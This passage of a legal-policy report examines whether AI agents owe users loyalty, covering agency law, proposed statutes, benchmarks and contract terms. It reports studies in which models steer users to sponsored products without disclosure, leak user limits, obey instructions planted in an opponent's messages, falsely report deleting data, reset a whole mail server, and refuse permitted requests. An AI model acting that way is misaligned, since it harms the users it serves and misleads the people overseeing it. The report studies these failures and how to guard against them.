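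Kolt doesn't address whether agency law applies to AI agents, but uses it as an "analytic lens" for finding problems. He observes that AI agents are not, by default, as loyal to their users as human legal agents are expected to be. He values fiduciary rules because they reveal conflicts of interest before anyone exploits them. As one safeguard, he suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. In Mara's case, it would have to explain the extra $25.

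Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for software, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Developers now commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An AI agent that buys at $450 can look helpful and harmless because the user gets a suitable product within budget, so Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the training goals. They think a requirement to avoid conflicts of interest in purchases may be precise enough for a company to meet and to show that it has met. They also raise the possibility of statutes protecting companies that pass rigorous tests.

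This approach can prevent a bad purchase, whereas a lawsuit can only compensate for one. But it gives Mara no claim against a provider that ignores it, and a provider that depends on commissions has a reason to ignore it. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of the models examined recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Riedl and Desai reply that good practice can protect a company in court, as it did when eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on measures against counterfeits, won a lawsuit brought by Tiffany. However, Tiffany could find counterfeits on eBay's site and had the money to sue, while Mara does not know about the $425 offer.

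The same problem affects Dean Ball's proposal in *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*. Ball doubts that anyone can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance. Judges have developed agency law over centuries by dealing with awkward situations, such as a furniture mover who stops for packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits a car on the way. Ball wants them to keep adapting it, with help from a new kind of court or arbitration body. Users would be responsible for their AI agents as they are for other tools, unless the software went wildly beyond its assigned scope. The user agreement and the prompt would define that scope, and perhaps the system prompt would too, depending on whether the user knew about it.

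Ball mainly discusses who is responsible for what an AI agent does, not whether a provider owes its user loyalty. The exception for software that goes wildly beyond its scope might free Mara from responsibility for a $900 laptop, but a $450 purchase is within her limit. Case-by-case adaptation also depends on people bringing cases, and to bring this one, Mara would have to discover the cheaper offer, learn about the deal behind the choice and decide that $25 was worth a dispute.

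### A duty imposed by statute

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) conclude in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that the duty will have to come from legislation or regulation. They argue that the common law is unlikely to impose it on companies because agency requires the principal to exercise direct control over the legal agent's actions. That test is stricter than the Restatement's, under which the principal needs only a right of control and legal agents are expected to use judgment. Still, uncertainty over what control a user has makes the common law a poor foundation for consumer protection.

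Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that disclosure is enough without a duty behind it. A notice helps someone who has the time and skill to weigh it and can go elsewhere. But a person using an AI agent may never see the options it rejected, and may have let it click through routine steps such as accepting a website's terms. One of their examples is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which launched in April 2025 and became part of "Alexa for Shopping" in May 2026. It buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. They say users do not learn how the service weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but they do not show that it has done so.

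Their proposed duty would fall both on the company that trains the model and on the company that offers the AI agent to users. In Mara's purchase, both are providers. They would have at least four obligations:

1. **Disclose conflicts.** They should reveal any material commercial relationship that could influence the AI agent's decisions, such as referral fees, affiliate links and revenue sharing.
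2. **Do not steer.** They must ensure that the AI agent does not push users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. An example is a travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.
3. **Limit the use of data.** They should use what they learn through the AI agent only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and sales to third parties would need informed consent.
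4. **Ask before high-stakes actions.** They should get the user's express consent before certain actions, or in sensitive fields that a statute defines, such as financial services.

The first obligation would reveal the deal with the $450 seller. The second is less certain to help, because a court would have to decide whether paying about 6% too much "materially" undermines Mara's interests. The Restatement has no such threshold for a secret commission. On data, Genasci Smith and colleagues stay closer to the traditional rule. They compare a provider to a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

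To keep the duty narrow, they borrow a limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US pensions statute. ERISA makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. On this model, Mara's provider would owe her loyalty while its AI agent chose and bought the laptop, but could still act as an ordinary business when it sold her a subscription to the app. This answers the worry that a fiduciary duty would cover everything a technology company does. It also invites disputes about which actions the duty covers. If the provider shows Mara a sponsored laptop before she gives any instruction, and she then asks the AI agent to buy it, the provider steered her choice before the duty began.

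Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with heavily regulated sectors, such as healthcare and finance, so the duty of loyalty probably wouldn't cover Mara's laptop at first. The duty would cover the investment of Jonas's $400,000, but it protects the user on whose behalf the AI agent acts, and in his case that user is the trust company. If the software firm steered the money toward funds that paid the firm, the trust company would have the claim for disloyalty, and Jonas would depend on the trust company to pursue it.

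Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to achieve little on their own, even if the statute lets users sue, because users cannot see the steering and each loses a small amount. They also want Congress to require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed as a discussion draft in June 2026, would ban AI agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

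### The older debate about information fiduciaries

In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries". He argued that they should owe their users duties similar to those of a financial adviser because they collect and use vast amounts of personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed this idea into a duty of loyalty for digital platforms. They thought such a duty would deal with the platforms' power better than asking people to consent to privacy notices.

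Lina Khan and David Pozen challenged the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). One of their objections was that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Cheong and colleagues, who cite them, list further reasons why platforms fit agency law badly. A platform serves many users with conflicting interests, and it shapes the flow of information to all of them rather than acting for any one. Its users also rarely entrust it with a particular task.

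Delegation removes the last two difficulties. Mara gives the social network that arranges her news feed no instruction against which a court could measure its loyalty, but she tells her shopping agent to buy a laptop for under $500. If the agent can buy the same machine for $425 or $450, its choice is easy to judge. Cheong and colleagues have doubts, but they accept that AI agents given a goal are much closer to human legal agents than earlier digital services were.

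Conflicts between users remain, and human brokers face them too. The same provider may supply AI agents to both Mara and the shop. Agency law handles this kind of conflict by requiring informed consent from both sides. Two users may also want the last discounted laptop. A provider with millions of users would need standing rules for this, such as serving whoever asked first, and would have to tell users what the rules are.

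Genasci Smith and colleagues answer the concern about shareholders by arguing that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This is persuasive legally, since directors have to run a company within whatever duties a statute imposes. It is less helpful in resolving the business problem. A provider that charges Mara a fee can afford to send her to the cheapest shop. One that offers its AI agent for free and relies on sellers' commissions would have to change how it earns money, or persuade her to knowingly accept the conflict of interest.

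The other unresolved issue is how the provider may use the user's data after the task ends. Mara's task ends when the laptop arrives, but the provider may still know her budget, her address and what she nearly bought. A duty tied only to the task would end just when that information became useful for something else. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a data obligation that covers every later use of what the company learned through the AI agent. In that respect, their proposal returns to Balkin's original idea.

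### Loyalty and unlawful orders

Even a loyal AI agent should not do everything its user wants. Suppose Mara tells her agent to get a student discount by entering a false student number. A human assistant could refuse, since section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions. Cheong and colleagues add that a legal agent who declines an instruction must tell the principal.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse such orders. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it would break the law out of loyalty to its principal. Penalties do not deter software, so the refusal has to be part of its design. Riedl and Desai likewise recommend training AI agents to be loyal except where an action would violate the law.

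Complete control by the user is a poor test of whether a provider owes loyalty. If Mara could change the training, the system prompt and the filters, she would have a stronger claim to be a principal, but she could also remove whatever stops the AI agent from committing fraud for her. Someone else therefore has to keep part of the control, and when the agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider is the most natural choice.

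The provider can then use the same hidden instructions for good and bad purposes. Rules that make a system refuse harmful requests can also help it cheat the user in a purchase, which Desai and Riedl call a paradox. The reasons behind the two are easy to tell apart. The system refuses to enter a false student number because the law already forbids Mara to use one, so the refusal takes away nothing she had a right to. It favors the $450 seller because doing so brings the provider income.

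Loyalty is harder to judge when no crime or commission is involved. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent that buys a phonograph for $350 when another seller has the identical model for $300, because the more expensive seller is committed to ending animal cruelty and the agent's training led it to favour that value. They regard this as a failure of loyalty too, and on the legal test they are right, since no law required the user to spend the extra $50. Kolt argues that AI agents should be loyal to a broader set of interests as well as to their users, because their widespread use will affect many other people. Desai and Riedl object that such a standard can leave developers without a way to decide whose preference counts when interests conflict.

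Legal limits are clearer than a general appeal to values, but they are also uncertain in places. If Mara asks her AI agent to browse through a foreign server because the shop charges less there, she may be breaching the shop's terms without committing any offence. A cautious provider could make its agent refuse every doubtful request, which would reduce the provider's legal risk but leave Mara to pay the higher price. If the agent had to report and explain each refusal, she could at least challenge it or place the order herself.

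## How well AI agents meet the duties of a human agent

The duties of a human legal agent are a useful yardstick for judging AI agents, even though software owes its user no duties. Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents choose in the user's interest, keep secrets, report truthfully, work carefully and follow instructions. Most of the commercial models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so a bad score shows how well the products sold at that time performed, not the best that was possible in December 2026.

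### Loyalty when the provider has a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much like Mara's $450 laptop. They had 23 language models recommend flights for a booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper unsponsored one. It made this choice 100 times for each combination of reasoning setting and type of customer.

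Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor. Under agency law, an agent owes rich and poor principals the same loyalty.

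In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models brought up the sponsored one, they failed to make the sponsorship clear 65% of the time on average. In law, that omission would undermine any consent to the conflict of interest, even without a false statement.

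Telling the models to act only for the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The models only gave advice, and the researchers wrote the system prompt. The results therefore show how easily a provider could make a model act against its user's interests, but they don't measure how many providers do this.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), some as recent as April 2026. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. In a test where the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 trials.

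Maier and colleagues also tried short additions to the customer's message. The best one asked for a neutral table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1% on the open-weight models and to zero on the other two. They conclude that teaching people to ask such questions is the strongest remedy they measured. Much of the effect may come from asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, because that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4% on the open-weight models. Mara could probably get the $425 laptop by asking for the cheapest, but only if her AI agent finds it. The experiment gave the model both flights, whereas Mara's agent has to search for offers.

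### Negotiating without giving the user away

An AI agent that bargains for someone holds information the other side would like to have. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over such things as refunds, medical bills and used goods. The AI agent gets a limit it must never go beyond, a range of offers it must ask the user about first, and a file of facts, some of them private. A scripted opponent bargains with it using one of seven tactics. If the AI agent reveals the user's limit, the opponent offers exactly that and doesn't move from it.

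The software records every step, so a program can find most breaches in the log without anyone judging the tone of a message.

| Duty | What counts as a failure | Rate across 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepting terms worse than the user's current limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
| Obedience to authority | Making a deal or sharing a document without a required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the user's limit | 2–80% |
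| Candour | Asking the user to approve an amount nobody has offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Not taking a complaint higher when a company stonewalls | 25–93% of negotiations with stonewalling |

Liu calls a negotiation a "faithful success" if it ends in the right outcome with no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu scores candour and diligence separately. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the right outcome is for the AI agent to walk away. A simple program that accepted every opening offer reached a deal every time, but 99% of those deals went past the user's limit.

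Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across models. A rule-based program written for the purpose scored 92%, although its author knew how the scenarios were built. Models that closed more deals tended to score higher on faithful success, but 48% of all deals involved at least one breach. Even the best model made costly mistakes. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The AI agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

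The loyalty test is narrower than the legal duty because it catches only deals beyond the user's limit. An AI agent that paid $450 for Mara's laptop when the same one was available for $425 would pass. Liu measures the quality of the bargain separately, on a scale from 0 for a deal at the user's limit to 1 for the best deal available. The best model averaged 0.32, and the rule-based program averaged 0.70.

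The opponent was also harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu tested only open-weight models of moderate size, with reasoning switched off or set low, and none of the leading commercial models. Still, the spread from 6% to 75% suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Cheong and colleagues that AI agents as a class cannot fulfil these duties.

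### What an AI agent can report about itself

A legal agent must pass on facts its principal would want to know. Cheong and colleagues describe a case that Natalie Shapira and others recorded in 2026, in which an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory and later told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session, which the model could read. A human assistant who said this would probably be lying or careless, but the AI agent apparently did not distinguish between the file and the session text. This single case shows that such false reports can happen, but not how often they do.

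Asking an AI agent to explain itself is not a reliable check either. Cheong and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Miles Turpin and others in which models' written reasoning left out things that had influenced their answers, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. Mara would learn more from a log, kept by separate software, of the offers her AI agent found than from the agent's explanation of its choice.

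She may also want to know what a task will cost before it starts. AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempt 500 programming tasks four times each. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Typically, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

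Spending more did not reliably improve the work. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the AI agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. All the models also underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

Cheong and colleagues treat this as a failure of disclosure, but the estimate does not have to come from the AI agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (August 2026) shows that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new programming task, and that a more careful specification substantially cuts the cost of some tasks. A provider could show users that kind of estimate or cap the bill. Neither study covers shopping, where costs may well vary less, and users who pay a flat subscription would not bear the variation directly.

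### Care and consistency

An average success rate doesn't show how reliable an AI agent is, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy. Its twelve measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids doing serious harm when it does fail.

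To measure how consistent an AI agent's outcomes are, the researchers run it several times on each task and record the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the AI agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed.

Suppose two shopping agents each get half of their errands right. One always succeeds at the same errands and always fails at the others, so it scores 1. The other has an even chance on every errand, so it scores 0. Mara could learn which errands to give the first, but she could never trust the second without checking its work. Even an AI agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores only 0.64.

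Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They leave the harm done by failures out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Cheong and colleagues give an example of such a failure, taken from Shapira's work, in which an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

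The study looks at ordinary variation and accidental faults, not at attempts to influence the AI agent, which sellers can make through page design alone. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) tested six leading models that operated software through its screens and found them highly susceptible to the nudges that designers use on people. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not remove the effect, and it helped mainly the providers' flagship models to resist default options. If a shop adds a $15-a-month support plan to the basket by default, Mara's AI agent may leave it there even though the agent's provider has nothing to gain.

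### Obedience, including obedience to the wrong person

A legal agent can breach its duty of obedience by doing too little or too much. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report published in April for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tests for both. Greenwood wrote a contract that set out an AI agent's duties, and a permissions file that limited each purchase to $200 and listed approved sellers. He put the terms of both into the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and gave the model 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Rule-based checks looked for particular features in each reply, such as an offer to let the user confirm a purchase. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the whole reply matched the conduct Greenwood expected.

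The replies passed every rule-based check that he reports as applicable, but the conflict-of-interest check applied to only three of the 47 scenarios. The confirmation check applied to all 47, and it passed even replies in which the AI refused to help and so had no purchase to confirm.

The judge graded more strictly, passing all seven business replies but only 33 of the 40 consumer replies (82.5%). Greenwood found that all seven failures were refusals of requests the AI agent had permission to carry out. The agent would not give the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it treated a list of approved sellers as a list of everything it could do. Some of the grading is open to dispute. One failure was a refusal to produce a credit report on a named man for the user to give to a bank, and a cautious human assistant might have refused too.

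Greenwood warns that the pass rates describe these 47 scenarios and are not broad validation. They are weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, because GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and only wrote replies in this test, without buying anything. The results do suggest that a long list of duties can make a model too cautious to be useful unless the list also tells it to carry out permitted work.

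Liu provides better evidence about AI agents that exceed their authority. In some negotiations the user tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the deals made after that met the old limit but not the new one. Liu also tested a program that checked each binding step. In the one model tested, it removed nearly all unauthorised deals, but it did not stop the model revealing secrets because it did not check messages.

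Obedience also requires an AI agent to distinguish people with authority to instruct it from everyone else. Liu planted instructions in the opponent's messages, and the models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. One message, disguised as an automated compliance check, asked for the customer's passport number and home address, and the AI agent supplied both. Cheong and colleagues report another of Shapira's cases, in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner called a request urgent.

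### Could a benchmark become a professional standard?

Section 8.08 of the Restatement compares a legal agent with others who do similar work. Cheong and colleagues argue that no such comparison exists for AI agents. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes, peer review and insurers have built up a shared idea of what a competent broker or surgeon does. AI agents have benchmarks, but developers use these to improve and rank models, and a court cannot learn from a high rank what conduct is acceptable.

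That is true today but could change. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, expect the standard of care to depend on the context and to develop as the technology and people's understanding of it mature. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes one way this could happen, based on *Bolam*, an English medical negligence case. Under *Bolam*, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts as proper, provided that the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. A future standard from the US standards agency NIST could become such a practice for AI developers. This would help Mara against a provider that ignored the standard, but a provider that met it would have a defence even if she had lost money.

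Setting a standard for AI agents would first require deciding which agents to compare. Kolt notes that the Restatement takes special skills into account, so a specialised AI agent would face a higher standard than a general one doing the same work. He worries that large companies would then avoid building specialised AI agents and leave them to firms with fewer resources, whose products may be less safe. Setting standards by task would reduce the incentive to avoid specialisation. An AI agent that buys laptops would face the same test whether its provider sold it as a shopping expert or as a general assistant.

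A court would also need measurements that do not depend on the grader. Maier and colleagues had three AI models grade the same replies, and the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. Their first attempt gave 4.7%, because the grading model reached its token limit before answering. Checks on a log, like most of Liu's, avoid much of this problem, but they work best for duties that a program can define exactly.

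The tests must also have been run on the same product that acted. The results of Wu and colleagues imply that GPT-4o favoured the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues measured 45%, and think the most likely reason for the difference is that the model offered under that name had changed. A court would therefore need results for the same version of the model, with the same system prompt and tools, and usually only the provider could supply those. Cheong and colleagues want independent testers, so that providers cannot publish only the tests they pass.

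The hardest part of setting a standard for AI agents is deciding how well an agent must perform to meet it. Wu and colleagues compare models with one another, and Liu's best point of comparison is a program that no user could hire. Neither study shows how often a competent human assistant would make the same mistakes. A standard could instead compare an AI agent with others on the market, but if most of those favour sponsors, a provider could meet the standard with an agent that is no worse than the rest. A court could rely on the requirement of logical scrutiny to reject that defence.

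With those things in place, a benchmark could provide useful evidence in a case like Mara's. Suppose an independent tester ran 1,000 purchases in which identical laptops cost $425 and $450, and most AI agents picked the more expensive one fewer than ten times, while hers picked it 300 times. That would be good evidence that the product fell below the normal standard and that a provider who had tested it would have known, though it would not prove why the AI agent picked the more expensive laptop on the day she used it. Such a test would help Jonas less. There is a right choice between two identical laptops at different prices, but whether an investment makes or loses money doesn't settle whether it was prudent, so a tester would have to assess how the AI agent reached each decision as well as what it bought.

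## Contract terms for inspecting, approving and stopping an agent's actions

Mara can learn from a benchmark how often a product goes wrong. But to see or stop what her AI agent is doing at a given moment, she needs a right against the company that runs it. For most users, that right would have to come from the company's terms of service.

### What current terms give users

In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four companies agreed to act as a fiduciary, but none expressly denied being the user's legal agent. They achieved much the same practical result as a denial by warning users not to rely on the output, disclaiming warranties, making users responsible and capping liability. Subscribers got more capacity than free users but no better legal position.

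Little had changed for users by December. Google revised its general terms in July. OpenAI updated its service terms in November, adding a section on AI agents according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which means setting limits, reviewing actions and watching their accounts. These terms make Mara responsible for oversight but give her no right to the records she would need to carry it out.

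The table adds the liability caps and notice periods from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and compares them with those in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's general terms (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for actions | The user, including for purchases | The user, for "all Actions" | The user, for what they do with their account |
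| Cap on what a user can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Action log | No promise to consumers | No promise | No promise |
| Changes | 30 days' notice if new terms materially harm the user | May change the service at any time without notice | Reasonable notice of material changes that harm the user, except in urgent cases |

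Suppose Mara has paid $20 a month for a year, and her AI agent buys a $900 laptop that is $400 over her limit and that the shop won't take back. Even if she proves that the provider broke its contract, the liability caps mean she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. The caps apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it (cover its losses) if their use leads to a claim, while OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses.

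One phrase in OpenAI's new section might help Mara. It leaves the user to decide "what access, authority, and instructions" an AI agent gets, which sounds much like the control that agency law requires. OpenAI could reply that the words describe someone setting up a tool.

Providers offer controls as product features. In June 2026 OpenAI and Visa announced that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the example of an order for wireless headphones under $150, which is close to Mara's errand, and describes card credentials tied to one AI agent. A cap built into the payment system is safer than one written in a prompt, which the AI model could misread. But unless the provider promises in the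 contract that the cap will work, it can usually withdraw the feature, and a user whose cap failed would need some other basis for a claim.

### Nine terms that would create control

| Term | Trigger | What the provider must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and spending limits | An action would go beyond the task, the approved sellers or the cap | Block it with software outside the model | A $15-a-month plan stays under the cap every month |
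| Access to action logs | The user asks, or a task ends | Supply the offers found, the steps taken and the permission for each | The log leaves out rejected offers |
| Outside audit | A fixed date, or a serious incident | Open its records and systems to an independent tester | The provider chooses the tester and the questions |
| Notice of model changes | A new model, system prompt or tool | Warn the user and offer the old version or a way out | The notice doesn't explain what will be different |
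| Approval before listed actions | An action on the list, such as any payment over $250 | Wait for a yes and show the alternatives | The user approves unread, or the AI agent splits one payment into three |
| Suspension on demand | The user presses "stop" | Halt the work, cut off account access and tell counterparties | A purchase is already under way |
| Return of data and assets | The contract ends, or the user asks | Hand back money and records, and cancel credentials | The records come in a format that no other service can read |
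| Disclosure of commissions | Someone pays the provider for a sale or a ranking | Name the payer and the amount before the purchase | A general notice that the provider "may earn commission" |
| Indemnity | An action outside the limits causes a loss | Repay the user and cover claims by others | A liability cap, or a provider with no money |

A log should include the offers that the AI agent rejected. A $450 laptop looks like a reasonable purchase unless the log shows that the agent passed over one at $425. The provider also has to keep the log for longer than users typically take to notice a problem. An audit covers things that no single user could inspect, such as system prompts and commission deals. It costs far too much to commission for one laptop purchase, but thousands of users can share a single report.

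A clause requiring notice of model changes is hard to draft. OpenAI's 30-day notice period applies to changes in its terms, so it might not cover a new model under the same terms. If a provider sent a notice for every small update, users would soon ignore them all. A change in the model's behaviour would be a better trigger. The provider could rerun a fixed test, such as 1,000 purchases with a choice between the two identical laptops, and warn users if the share of purchases going to the more expensive one changed by more than two percentage points.

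A suspension term should also settle who pays for what the agent does after the user presses "stop". If the provider bears the cost of any purchase made more than a minute later, Mara must still pay the shop for the laptop bought at 10:05, but she can recover the $480 from the provider. For Jonas's trust, an abrupt halt could come after a sale but before the matching purchase. The trust company's licence could therefore define a safe state, in which the AI agent cancels open orders, places no new ones and leaves existing holdings alone.

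Kolt observes that human legal agents often do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it because they are not competent at the task. An indemnity puts the cost of that harm on the provider, which can improve the software or at least stop offering it for work it does badly. Stern and Greenwood suggest insurance like the policies that cover professionals' errors, which would also help when the provider could not pay.

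### Observable Contractual Loyalty

Under Greenwood's proposal, Observable Contractual Loyalty, providers would promise specific loyal behaviour that an outsider can check. The contract would create the duties, so the user would not have to prove that the provider is a legal agent.

The proposal uses the same kind of contract and permissions file as Greenwood's tests. The contract covers the provider's duties, the user's responsibilities, data handling and who bears which losses. The drafter writes each duty as conduct that a tester could observe. Loyalty, for instance, becomes "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". If Mara's provider had agreed to that, buying the $450 laptop because of an undisclosed deal would be a breach of contract, regardless of what a court decided about agency.

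A company can make such promises without having built the model. A small firm could build a shopping service on a large company's model and, in its own terms, accept duties that the large company refuses. The small firm would then bear the risk that the model misbehaves, probably with little recourse against the large company.

Greenwood's main evidence that providers could accept this is that software companies serving law firms often agree to a limited agency role with strict confidentiality. They do so because of *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court held that attorney-client privilege can cover communications with an accountant who acts as the lawyer's agent and is necessary to the legal advice. By contrast, the court in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) held that neither privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers applied where a criminal defendant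 had used the consumer version of Claude on his own initiative to prepare material for his defence.

Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice. That seems right, but law firms insist on these duties because they could hardly use the software otherwise. People buying laptops don't put this pressure on providers.

A list of promises is also weaker than a fiduciary duty in two ways. First, a fiduciary may not exploit gaps in its instructions, but a contract covers only what its drafter thought of. If the seller gave Mara's provider free advertising instead of a commission, Mara and the provider could argue over whether that was "vendor compensation". Second, unless the contract provides otherwise, Mara would normally recover her $25 loss but not the provider's $90 gain.

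Greenwood himself warns that a provider is "performing, not contracting" if it publishes such a document without making it part of the user agreement. The software must also enforce the limits, because a promise to ask before spending more than $200 does little to protect the user if the system doesn't hold the payment until the user approves it.

### When approval is worth its cost

Requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of delegating, but a simple calculation helps to choose which actions belong on the list. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a review catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of one review. On average, a review saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays when

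*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *c* | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 1% | 80% | $2 | $250 |
| Distracted user | 1% | 20% | $2 | $1,000 |
| User who approves almost without reading | 1% | 5% | $2 | $4,000 |
| Careful user, less reliable AI agent | 5% | 80% | $2 | $50 |
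| Professional checking a trade for Jonas's trust | 1% | 80% | $50 | $6,250 |

Approving without reading may cost much less than $2. If it costs 10 cents and the user still catches 5% of errors, the threshold falls to $200, so approval is worthwhile when the potential loss is $480. But its average net benefit is only 14 cents, compared with $1.84 for a careful review. If the user catches no errors, approval is never worth its cost.

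Asking more often can make *d* fall. Suppose Mara reads carefully when her AI agent asks only about losses above $250, but becomes distracted once it asks about every box of paper towels. Her threshold then rises to $1,000, and the extra requests make the important ones less useful. A short list of actions that need her approval is therefore likely to protect her better than a long one.

Her ability to catch a bad purchase depends as much on what the screen shows as on how carefully she reads it. She can spot a $900 price or the wrong model, but she can't tell that a laptop is needlessly expensive if the screen shows only the $450 offer. For disloyal choices, *d* is therefore close to zero until the provider also shows the $425 offer.

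Approving an AI agent's action also carries a legal risk for the user, because it may ratify a mistake. Terms like OpenAI's already made the user responsible for reviewing the agent's actions. A fair approval term would limit the user's approval to what the screen showed.

### Watching an AI agent that works faster than people

In practice, *d* depends on how closely people watch their AI agents. Stern and Greenwood doubt that human review is very effective, and point out that many users barely skim terms of service before agreeing to them. People may well check a $480 payment more carefully than pages of legal text, so their observation about terms of service is a reason to be cautious about *d* but not an estimate of it.

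Kolt argues more generally that even attentive users can't fully monitor an agent. Monitoring is incomplete even among humans, because people often delegate work they lack the skill to do, and so also lack the skill to check. Sometimes nobody can tell at the time whether a decision was sound, as with investment advice. AI agents make monitoring harder because they act quickly, at scale and in unexpected ways. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in asking people to supervise systems meant to outperform people.

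This is persuasive as an argument against checking every step, and less so against cheaper kinds of checking.

With sampling, a reviewer looks closely at a few actions chosen at random. Suppose the AI agent that invests Jonas's money makes thousands of trades, one in 100 is wrong, and a reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong ones. Checking 50 trades gives the reviewer about a one-in-three chance of finding an error, and checking 200 gives about a four-in-five chance. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault, though too late for the trades already made. The reviewer also needs a standard for what counts as a "wrong" trade, so Kolt's point about investment advice still applies.

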